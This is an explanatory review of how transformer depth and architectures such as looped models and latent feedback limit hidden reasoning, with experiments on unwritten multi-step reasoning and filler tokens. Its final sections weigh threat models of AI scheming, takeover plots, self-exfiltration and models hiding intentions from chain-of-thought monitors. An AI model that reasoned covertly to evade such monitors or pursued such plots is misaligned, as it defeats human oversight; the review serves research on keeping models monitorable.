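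Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no depth of a higher order when the model generates text, which is true of the total depth but not of the opaque serial depth. Writing T tokens takes about T · L layers in sequence with or without the feedback, and only the width of the connection changes. A standard model with 26 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has a chain of 26,000 layers, with a readable token after every 26. In the full-bandwidth version, a second path alongside the text can run through all 26,000 layers without passing through any token. Its opaque serial depth is of the same order as COCONUT's, with the number of generated tokens in place of T_cot.

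A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can also hold far more information than a token, up to 32,768 bits compared with fewer than 17. Because the model still writes ordinary text, a monitor might not detect the change.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to every layer. The attention step and the feed-forward network in a block can each take as input what that block and all the blocks above it produced at the previous position. The final vector is still part of the next token's input. The extra connections don't change the depth's order of growth, since there was already a path from the top layer to the bottom.

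### Diffusion models and stored activations

If a text diffusion model passes only readable tokens from one round of revision to the next, its opaque serial depth is that of a single round. Redwood Research gives LLaDA and Dream as examples. It suspects that even these models would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because they reason across the whole text at once and the intermediate versions are likely to look garbled. If the model also passes on vectors, as DiffusionGemma does, the depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as in a looped transformer. Whether this lifts the bound depends on whether the number of rounds is fixed or can grow with the text.

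A model could also save internal vectors in a memory and read them in later conversations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that no formula in L, T and D limits the depth of such a system. The model can repeatedly read a stored vector, work on it and save the result, so hidden computation can build up in memory across conversations. The depth can be limited only in terms of the number of writes to memory. If M writes in a row can build on one another, the depth is about M times that of a single pass.

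Redwood treats two other designs the same way. When AI agents in a group exchange vectors instead of text, the longest chain of exchanges determines the depth. In test-time training, the model adjusts its own weights while it works on an answer, and the changed weights can carry information from the last layer back to the first. Redwood is less worried about the simplest form, in which the model only learns to predict the text it is reading. It is more worried when developers have trained the model to change its weights in ways that improve its later answers, because this rewards the model for storing useful hidden results. Ordinary training between conversations doesn't count towards the depth.

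The table puts the formulas together, leaving out constant factors. T is the length of the whole text in tokens.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Growth with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | Logarithmic |
| Transformer that loops all its layers k times | kL(log T + log D) | Logarithmic if k is fixed; otherwise as fast as k |
| Mamba | L(log T + log D) | Logarithmic |
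| DeltaNet | L · log T · log D | Logarithmic |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | (L + T) log D | In proportion to the whole text |
| COCONUT | L · T_cot(log T + log D) | In proportion to the latent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | L · T_out(log T + log D), where T_out is the number of generated tokens | In proportion to the answer, including its chain of thought |
| Diffusion that passes on only tokens | L(log T + log D) | Logarithmic |
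| Diffusion that passes on vectors for k rounds | kL(log T + log D) | Logarithmic if k is fixed; otherwise as fast as k |
| Stored activations | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Grows with every use of the memory |

### What trained looped models gain

All these formulas describe what an architecture permits, but a trained model may not use the extra depth. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from looped transformers.

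Two projects from 2025 showed that looping works in models of a useful size. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huginn keeps improving on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, up to tens of loops. Ouro, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, loops its entire stack of layers. Trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, it performs as well as much larger standard models.

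These results overstate the benefit of looping, because a model that runs its layers four times uses about four times as much computation. *SMELT* (2026) observes that most studies compare looped models with standard models that have the same number of parameters, so the gain could come from the extra computation alone. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarizes the comparisons that use equal training computation. In these comparisons, looped models are worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but they match or beat standard models on reasoning tests. This is the expected result if looping adds serial steps but no extra room to store facts.

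The advantage on reasoning also appears in large training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) studied looped mixture-of-experts models at Meta, trained on the order of a trillion tokens. With equal training computation, a looped model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks. Looping may suit this architecture particularly well. *SMELT* cites a finding that tokens can go to different experts on each pass through the shared block, so the repeated layers don't have to perform the same computation each time.

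Xiong and colleagues made the most detailed study of how the gain depends on the number of loops. They did 592 training runs on educational web text, with models of 58 to 919 million parameters and up to 16 loops. They then fitted a formula that expresses the benefit of looping as extra parameters. If the shared block runs T times and training adjusts the weights for the last B of those loops, the block is worth

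g(T, B) = exp[1.112 · (1 − T^(−0.237) · B^(−1.022))]

times its actual number of parameters. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values:

| Loops | Shared block is worth, if training covers every loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 copies |
| 2 | 1.91 copies |
| 4 | 2.50 copies |
| 8 | 2.80 copies |
| 16 | 2.94 copies |
| No limit | 3.04 copies |

Running the block twice is worth nearly as much as having two separate blocks, but the next 14 loops together add only about one more block's worth. Developers often save computation by training only the last few loops, which reduces the benefit considerably. By the formula, 16 loops with only the last one trained are worth 1.71 separate blocks, less than two loops with both trained.

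When Xiong and colleagues could choose the model's size freely, models without loops made the best use of a given amount of training computation, though two loops came close. A model with 344 million parameters and two loops reached a slightly lower loss than an unlooped one with 471 million (2.36 compared with 2.37), but used 8% more training computation. So the main benefit of looping is a smaller model. When the model can't be made larger, for example because it has to fit on a particular device, the best number of loops rises slowly with the training budget. *Parcae* (2026) also finds that loops and training data should increase together when the size is fixed. In its models, with 140 and 370 million parameters, adding loops after training brings diminishing gains.

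The formula measures how well a model predicts web text, and most words in such text probably don't require a long chain of steps. A model could get almost no benefit from its ninth loop on average and still need it for a difficult problem, so the formula doesn't necessarily show a limit on hidden reasoning.

The studies suggest that developers currently have little reason to use many loops. Looped mixture-of-experts models commonly use two. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), models improved with up to four loops, but a fifth and sixth made no difference. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) recommends that one pass through the shared block make up 25% to 35% of the total depth after looping, which allows at most four loops. The prelude and coda run only once, so running the shared block twice in Xiong and colleagues' largest model increases its depth from 16 layers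 to 24, which is still less than the depth of many standard models.

### Why long loops are hard to train

Looped models are prone to sudden failures in training, because any error in the shared block repeats and can grow with every loop. *Looping Beyond Twice* tested its stabilizing techniques separately. Scaling down what each loop adds to the vectors did not by itself stop the loss from jumping beyond recovery at higher loop counts. Feeding in the prompt again at each loop, without the other techniques, gave worse and worse results as the number of loops increased. Both versions did worse than models without loops, and only the full combination of techniques was stable and did better than them.

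The usual remedy is to shrink the state slightly between loops. *Parcae* multiplies each number in the state by its own learned factor between 0 and 1. Zemtsov and colleagues argue that this makes the loop stable but damages the information it carries. Suppose one number shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per loop and another by a factor of 0.5. After ten loops, 35% of the first is left but only 0.1% of the second. Rescaling the vector can't undo this, because everything the model wrote in earlier loops now points in almost the same direction, which makes the intermediate results hard to distinguish in later loops.

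The proposed method divides the state into groups, shrinks all the numbers in a group by the same factor, and rotates them. The angles between vectors in the group stay the same, so the model can still distinguish them. The test task was to combine a list of 128 rearrangements of five objects, drawn either from all 120 possible rearrangements or from only the 60 that come from an even number of swaps (A5). The number of loops varied during training, up to 32. The table shows how often the models got the final arrangement right, averaged over ten runs.

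| Task and method | 16 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, separate factors | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| A5, best version with rotation | 81% | 89% | 93% |
| All 120 rearrangements, separate factors | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| All 120 rearrangements, best version with rotation | 71% | 81% | 84% |

Merging 128 rearrangements in pairs takes only seven rounds, so 16 loops might have been enough with ideal weights. The models needed far more loops and still made mistakes. With the same number of layers and loops, a small change to how the state passes between loops had a large effect on accuracy. So a low score from one looped model is weak evidence of what the next one can do.

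The models also kept improving at 48 loops, a number not used in training. Extra loops soon stop improving the prediction of web text, but they kept helping on a truly serial task. A test of whether a looped model can reason silently should therefore use serial tasks and more loops than the developer normally uses.

### What latent feedback learns

Training is also the main obstacle for the full-bandwidth transformer. A standard transformer can process all positions of a training text at once, but with latent feedback each position needs the vector from the one before. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the model over the whole text several times. After an ordinary first pass, each position receives the vector that its left-hand neighbour produced in the previous pass. With k passes, training covers feedback over k − 1 tokens.

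Wang and colleagues used a single pass for 75% of the training batches. When all the other batches had two passes, the model became unstable once the feedback ran longer than in training. When 3% of the batches had three passes, the model stayed stable even after 1,000 passes. Wang and colleagues don't know why so few three-pass batches are enough.

The largest models in the study had one billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning before their answers, as one would expect if the vectors held some intermediate results that would otherwise have been written out.

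However, the same experiments suggest that the models use very little of the depth that the feedback permits. After about three passes, further passes hardly changed the vectors or the loss. If each step of a chain of reasoning depended on the last over hundreds of tokens, the vectors would need hundreds of passes to settle. On the texts in these tests, three passes of a standard transformer would do almost the same computation, so the useful opaque depth was about three times that of a single pass, not hundreds or thousands of times. The training may explain this, since 97% of it covered at most one token of feedback and it rewarded predicting existing text. These experiments don't show what the same architecture would learn from long reinforcement learning on problems that reward hidden serial work.

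## Testing what models work out without writing

The results so far are mostly upper limits. With ideal weights, a model with 80 layers could combine about 262,000 rearrangements in one forward pass, or take up to 80 steps on a task whose steps can't merge. Training may find weights that do far worse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, say it is unclear how much the TC0 bound matters for frontier models with more than a hundred layers, and that limits on what models can learn may be tighter. To find out what trained models can do, researchers have to give them problems and stop them from writing out steps before they answer.

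### How to build the test

In a no-writing test, the model has to answer immediately, ideally with a single token, because an answer of several tokens gives it several forward passes. The tester also has to turn off any separate reasoning stage. GPT-5.4 has a setting for this, and with the open model Kimi K2.5, testers can insert an empty reasoning section before the answer.

Testers rate a problem's difficulty either by how long it takes a person or by how many steps it needs where each depends on the one before. Human time is easier to relate to real work, but it is a poor measure of serial depth because a person does one step at a time, while a model may do the same work in parallel. Counting dependent steps avoids this, but it requires problems whose structure the tester controls, and those tend to be artificial.

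Memorized answers can make a model look better at unwritten reasoning than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The question seems to require finding the year and then the host. But a model can skip both steps if it has often seen Johansson and the United States in the same texts, or if it simply names a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

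Guessing inflates accuracy more when there are fewer possible answers. A model that picks at random gets, on average, half the questions right with two options and a tenth with ten, so raw accuracy is misleading unless the tester corrects for guessing.

A low score can also mean the tester didn't get the model's best performance. Some models do much better with worked examples in the prompt, and better still after fine-tuning (further training on the task). But fine-tuning can teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do, and outsiders can't fine-tune some closed models.

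The questions also have to be hard enough. If every model gets every two-step question right, the scores give only a lower bound on how many steps the models can manage. The best tests let the tester keep adding steps until the models fail.

### Combining two facts

The simplest multi-step test is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then whom he married, so Lennon is the bridge between the two facts.

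Balesni and colleagues invented facts to rule out memorized answers. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, training also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, training included only the separate facts.

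On those 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts, and they mostly answered the combined question correctly if they could write out the steps. Without writing them out, they did no better than chance.

The failure doesn't seem to come from the facts being stored in the wrong layers. Information only moves up through the network, so the model can use Hay to look up a city only if the layers that store Hay's birthplace come after those that store Russ's marriage. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%, not zero. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the early layers of Llama on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces. This didn't help, and neither did rewarding the model for representing the spouse's name partway through the network,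 because it learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

However, the same kind of model, Llama, did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also succeeded when one of the facts was real. In that experiment the model learned, for example, that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to give the release year of her favourite language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65%, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out the steps. It had never seen Nadia and the year together, so it must have combined the two facts internally.

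This is solid evidence that models can take two dependent steps in one pass, though not reliably. The first experiment alone would have suggested that they can't do this at all. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the way a model represents Hay as an answer doesn't work well as the starting point for another lookup, but they don't know why one real fact makes such a difference.

Models may also have too few layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes a study by Eden Biran and colleagues, who found that models identify the bridge in early layers and do the second lookup in later ones. When the researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, they corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the models apparently computed the information they needed too late to use it. If so, a lookup takes several layers, and the one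 layer per step assumed earlier is too few.

This explanation assumes that each lookup has its own stretch of layers, in the same order as the steps of the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions that assumption for chains of two to four facts. It is therefore probably unsafe to estimate the number of hidden steps in a model by dividing its total number of layers by the number one lookup seems to take.

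Some newer models can combine three facts. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly without writing. The questions used real facts, so memorization is harder to rule out than with invented ones.

### Following a path

Trivia questions test recall as well as reasoning. The task in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) avoids this by putting everything the model needs into the prompt. Each prompt describes a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length start from one central point. It lists the connections between points and names the centre and the end of one branch. The model must name the first point after the centre on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections to do better than guessing.

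Xu and colleagues define the number of planning steps as the length of a branch. Tracing a branch back from its end to its first point takes one fewer lookup, so seven planning steps require six lookups in a row. They leave out branches of length two because a single lookup solves them.

The table gives the longest branches on which each model beat guessing.

| Model | Preparation | Planning steps |
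|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from random weights | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures use a lenient definition of success. A model only had to beat guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that guessing would produce about once in 100,000 tests. GPT-5.4 may therefore get many seven-step problems wrong.

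In other respects the test is unusually hard. Each model trained on branches of a single length and learned only from whether its final answer was right, so it couldn't learn to take two steps first and then extend the method to three. Typically, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. It then either found the whole method, after which it was nearly always right, or memorized the training maps and never improved.

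Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding the method. No model learned anything from training on branches of six, seven or eight steps, but models trained on five-step branches could solve some problems of up to eight steps. When they failed on the longer branches, they often picked a point on the right branch but not the first one, as if they had traced the path back and stopped too soon. Qwen 2.5 7B made this mistake in 95% of its errors.

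Models that learned to write out the path solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed those steps from its training. It then solved six-step problems perfectly without writing, at least on maps with two branches, whereas training directly on the answers had got it to only three steps.

So the ceiling in the table comes from how the models were trained, not from their architecture. The six-layer models that Saparov and colleagues trained on a mixture of short and long routes could search 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues accept this but still conclude that current models have to write out complex reasoning, which their experiments don't fully support. Ordinary training data also mixes easy and hard versions of many problems, and a developer could deliberately train a model to shorten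 its written reasoning.

Large language models, however, haven't learned to follow long paths without writing out the steps, despite plenty of mixed training data. With instructions only, the models in the study managed three to five steps, and even with examples in the prompt, none got beyond seven. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than GPT-4o, managed only one more step when neither had examples. Size mainly helped with maps that had more branches. Larger models easily solved maps with many branches but failed on a map with only 13 points in two branches of six.

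### Mathematics and filler tokens

In December 2025 Greenblatt measured how well models do mathematics without writing, using the time a person needs for a problem as the measure of its difficulty. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Claude estimated the human times, so the exact figure is uncertain. The result also doesn't show how many dependent steps the model can do, because a person spends some of the 3.5 minutes on work that a model can do in parallel or has memorized.

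Greenblatt also found that recent models do better if the prompt contains filler tokens, which was a new result. On the three-hop questions, counting up to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Nobody is known to have trained it specifically to use filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but warns against assuming the same of larger models.

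Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in open models, where they could also examine the internal vectors. They used four kinds of question:

- One fact plus a given number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- The sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- A letter in a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.
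- A short chain of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?"

The equations are the best test of serial work because the model can't look anything up. In one example, it has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243 and subtract 79 to get 164. Each step after the first uses the previous result.

| Question | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
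| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Each figure comes from at least 637 questions. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected in a model whose mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B gained a little on letters and nothing on addition.

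Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself, and did so in 71% of attempts after seeing examples and being told not to reason in words. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

Fixed filler tokens help a lot with a chain of equations, even though in theory they give a model more room for parallel work but no more serial steps. To see why, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into tokens. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the chain at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

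This fits the theory well. The filler let the model do the same short computation more reliably, with no sign of a longer one. The result also means DeepSeek V3 has enough layers for all four steps, even though it failed on more than two thirds of the equations without filler. Testing it only without filler would have underestimated its ability.

### Changing the hidden steps

The logit lens can reveal a value that the model never uses, so finding 81 in the middle of the network doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the hidden value and see whether the answer changes.

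Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of similar questions and copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one run into the other. If one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the other asks the same about someone who died at 60, the answers are 128 and 153. Copying the filler keys and values from the second run into the first should push the model's answer towards 153.

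With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and it became the output in 13% of cases. This shows that the model recalled a fact and then added to it, and that its computation at the filler positions contributed to the result.

The equation test used 409 pairs that differed in the value in the middle of the chain (81 in the example). The other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place. The model's output changed in 35% of cases, but it matched the other question's answer in only 6%. Usually the change just produced a wrong answer, so the filler positions contain part of the computation, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

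The test on sums of two facts was more precise. The two values tended to appear at different filler positions. Copying only the 12 positions where the first value was readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect. When the model got a sum wrong, both facts were usually still there but their total was missing. The model can recall the facts in parallel, so this task too involves only two dependent steps.

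Brauer and colleagues could often recover these hidden values without knowing what to look for. They ranked the tokens that the logit lens found across the filler positions, gave the top 50 to another language model, and asked it to name the hidden numbers or words. The better of the two Claude models used as judges succeeded on 82% to 94% of the questions that the tested model had answered correctly. However, the values were single numbers or names, and nobody had trained the models to hide them. No single token corresponds to an intention to deceive, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their method would detect such an intention.

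### Looking ahead in chess and in text

None of these tasks requires a model to choose its current action based on a planned later one. The first good evidence that a model can do this within a single pass came from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The network is a transformer with one token position for each square of the board, and it can suggest a strong move without searching through possible continuations.

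Researchers studied Leela, a transformer that plays chess, by replacing its internal vectors for single squares with vectors from a slightly different game. In some positions, Leela's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the square where its following move would land. A simple classifier trained on Leela's internal vectors could also predict the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy when one line of play was clearly best. This amounts to a plan of three dependent moves: Leela's own, the opponent's reply and Leela's next. The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but it is weak evidence of how far a language model does so, because Leela plays only chess and has learned from an enormous number of games.

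In 2025, Anthropic researchers found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers found an internal feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) that represented the rabbit before the model had written the second line. When they changed this feature, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

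Although the rhyme is seven words ahead, the experiment shows about two dependent hidden steps, selecting a target word and then selecting the next word to fit it. The model produces each word of the line in a separate forward pass, with the words already written as input. A model can therefore keep the same target over a long stretch of text without a long chain of reasoning in any single pass.

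Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation caused it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word in the text before it. Being able to read a future word from the model's vectors isn't enough, because some future words are easy to predict without planning.

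Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task is to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model they analysed in this way did this consistently. In that model, features for "accountant" activated other features that make "a" or "an" more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen set the accountant features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the same features by five made the right article much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the features could act only directly on the output, so there were intermediate steps, though the chain is again only about two steps long.

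Another task adds a calculation. To continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" correctly, the model has to work out that one dog remains before it chooses between "is" and "are". Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the right verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of longer planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly by a simpler method. It began the second line without having selected a rhyme word. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound from the end of the first line and produced a word to match.

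Researchers tested whether a model's features for a rhyme affect the line it writes by suppressing those for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the features did affect the last word. But the models didn't change the rest of the line to lead up to it. With the new features still strengthened, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of its original line as after the words it had written for the new rhyme. A few features did affect short phrases, so that the model wrote "in the" before "night", and such features were more common in larger models.

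The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku may reflect model size, since all of Qwen's planning abilities improved with scale. The absence of long-range planning at 14 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that developers deploy now. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model continues from the correct word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation hurts its later performance, and it may learn to plan further ahead.

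## Weighing the argument that hidden planning is limited

The best supported of the claim's four premises is that a model can get more dependent steps only by emitting tokens. In a standard transformer, this follows from how its layers are connected. It stops being true only if developers build one of the architectures with loops or hidden feedback.

The argument assumes that one forward pass has room for only a few dependent steps, which is true only for some tasks. If the steps can be merged in pairs, a few dozen layers could cover hundreds or thousands of them. Otherwise, the number of layers limits the number of steps, and the large language models tested so far followed paths of at most seven steps without writing out their work.

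Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises, that dangerous plans need more steps than this and that people can understand the text.

### The case for the argument

The projects Redwood Research most wants to catch include a model setting up copies of itself inside its developer's systems without the usual safeguards, behaving well in training to gain power later, or plotting to disempower humanity. Redwood accepts that a model could consider many strategies in parallel, but eventually it would probably have to choose one, develop it and revise it. This work is serial because the model can't fix a flaw in a draft before the draft exists, so a shallow model would have to do it in text.

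Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the complexity of planning when outcomes depend on chance. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular plot is a hard planning problem.

*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, an early online essay on the subject, guesses that models built before 2030 will have fewer than 2,000 layers, and that finding an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps. The second guess comes from a comparison with people, who need minutes to come up with a complex deceptive plan. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so two minutes of thought allows up to 120,000 firings in a row. The comparison is loose because one layer does far more than one neuron, and the essay acknowledges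 that the brain may be less efficient than a trained network.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing and the model has 100. After each pass the model has to write down its progress, perhaps the first tenth of the plot, and a reader can catch it. The model would have to write something, but the text might reveal less of the plot than this argument assumes. Depth alone requires only ten passes with nine tokens between them, and nine tokens carry fewer than 153 bits, about as much as 19 typed characters. A real model would probably need many more tokens, because a half-finished plan doesn't fit into so little text. But the number of layers doesn't determine how many tokens it would need or how explicit they would be.

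*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models like DeepSeek-R1 can write long enough to think through takeover plans, yet their text in regular training environments shows no trace of scheming (performing well in training to protect long-term goals). This was true even of R1-Zero, whose developers did not train its reasoning to look harmless. If scheming needs more steps than fit into one forward pass, this is good evidence that these models weren't scheming. The evidence is much weaker if a model can decide to play along in a step or two.

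### Which premise depends on imitation

The architecture limits depth whatever the model has learned, but the text is readable because the model was trained on human writing.

Suppose two models each have 80 layers, so both have to pass long reasoning through tokens. One learned from human text and the other only from rewards for solving tasks. The word "harvest" probably means roughly the same thing in the first model as it does to people, but in the second it could mean anything that helped solve the tasks.

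| | Trained mainly to imitate human text | Trained mainly on rewards for results |
|---|---|---|
| Few serial steps between tokens | Long reasoning has to pass through text that people can probably read | Long reasoning has to pass through tokens that may mean nothing to people |
| Many serial steps between tokens | People can probably read the text, but it may leave out long reasoning | People may be unable to read the text, and it may leave out long reasoning |

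Current reasoning models fall between the two columns, because developers first train them on human text and then use reinforcement learning. Korbak is fairly optimistic about them. He cites work suggesting that a model's chain of thought reflects its reasoning better on harder tasks, and thinks researchers exaggerate the problem by testing tasks that don't need written reasoning. He also says models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought when told to.

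More recent evidence is less reassuring. Redwood Research, citing OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that frontier models seem to have reasonably strong control over their chains of thought. It added that ordinary development puts some pressure on models not to show bad intentions, for example when training on final answers also changes how a model reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models struggled to get past a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning, but they expect that fine-tuning would eventually enable models to do so.

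Redwood still sees an advantage in low depth. A model that can reason at length in its hidden vectors can more easily stop writing down bad intentions than one that has to reason in text.

### Harm that takes few steps

An agent with authority over payments can do harm by approving one it should refuse. This yes-or-no choice may need no plan. Korbak and colleagues expect more cases like this as it becomes routine to trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

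Skill can also reduce how much planning an AI needs. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* accepts that an AI with extraordinary hacking ability might defeat humanity with very little planning, by following the sort of plan that GPT-2, a weak early model, would write for a science-fiction story.

The best reply is that the number of steps depends partly on the agent's surroundings. If a large payment needs a second approval from someone the agent doesn't control, the agent has to work out how to get that approval, and this may take enough steps that some of the reasoning appears in its text. Limits on what an agent can do therefore make the depth argument more useful. They help less against a very skilled agent, which may also get around them easily.

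So anyone applying the argument to a model has to consider a particular job, go through the harmful actions open to an agent in that job, and estimate how many steps each one takes.

### Plans that training has already worked out

A model may not need to work out a plan if training has stored the results of that work in its weights. Chess is the clearest example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict how good each move is. The scores used for training came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, which searched ahead for 50 milliseconds per move.

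The network scores every legal move and the software plays the highest-scoring one, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data, so memorizing positions can't explain its success. Stockfish had done the searching before the game, and 16 layers were enough to approximate the results.

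Measures of depth leave out training, so they can't show whether a model has learned to do several written steps in one pass. Redwood Research's count, for example, would stay the same after such training, because the pass doesn't get any deeper.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make written steps unnecessary. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that learned to judge loan applications by an unstated rule, such as approving only Canadians. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Andy Arditi made it answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Random guessing would give 50%. The model kept writing reasoning that it mostly no longer needed. But this is weak evidence about long plans, because a rule like this takes only a step or so to apply.

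Defenders of the depth argument can reply that a stored policy needs a lot of training. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on 15.3 billion move evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. The network was still much weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. The standard formula predicts that, with this gap, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish.

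Nothing similar exists for a takeover. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* argues that a model gets no reward for carrying out the first 1% of a takeover plan, so training doesn't reinforce the habits needed to complete it. It also notes that no group of people has ever gained free control of humanity's future, so there is no proven method to copy.

This is a good reply for takeover, but not for fraud or computer break-ins, which people have carried out many times and described in detail. A model could learn such methods from text alone. It could also learn parts of a plan. If a plan has 30 steps and the model already knows routines that cover six steps each, it only has to combine five routines. Redwood adds that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a deeper one might pick up abilities it couldn't have developed by itself.

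The depth argument therefore applies to the steps that are new to a model. To count those steps, we need to know about the model's training as well as its architecture.

### Searching in parallel

A model could also compare many complete plans at once instead of improving one plan step by step. To see how far this can replace depth, suppose a plan has ten parts with ten options each. Only one option works for each part, and which one depends on all the earlier choices. Testing each part before going on to the next takes at most 100 tests, in ten rounds, while a planner with only one round may have to test all ten billion combinations.

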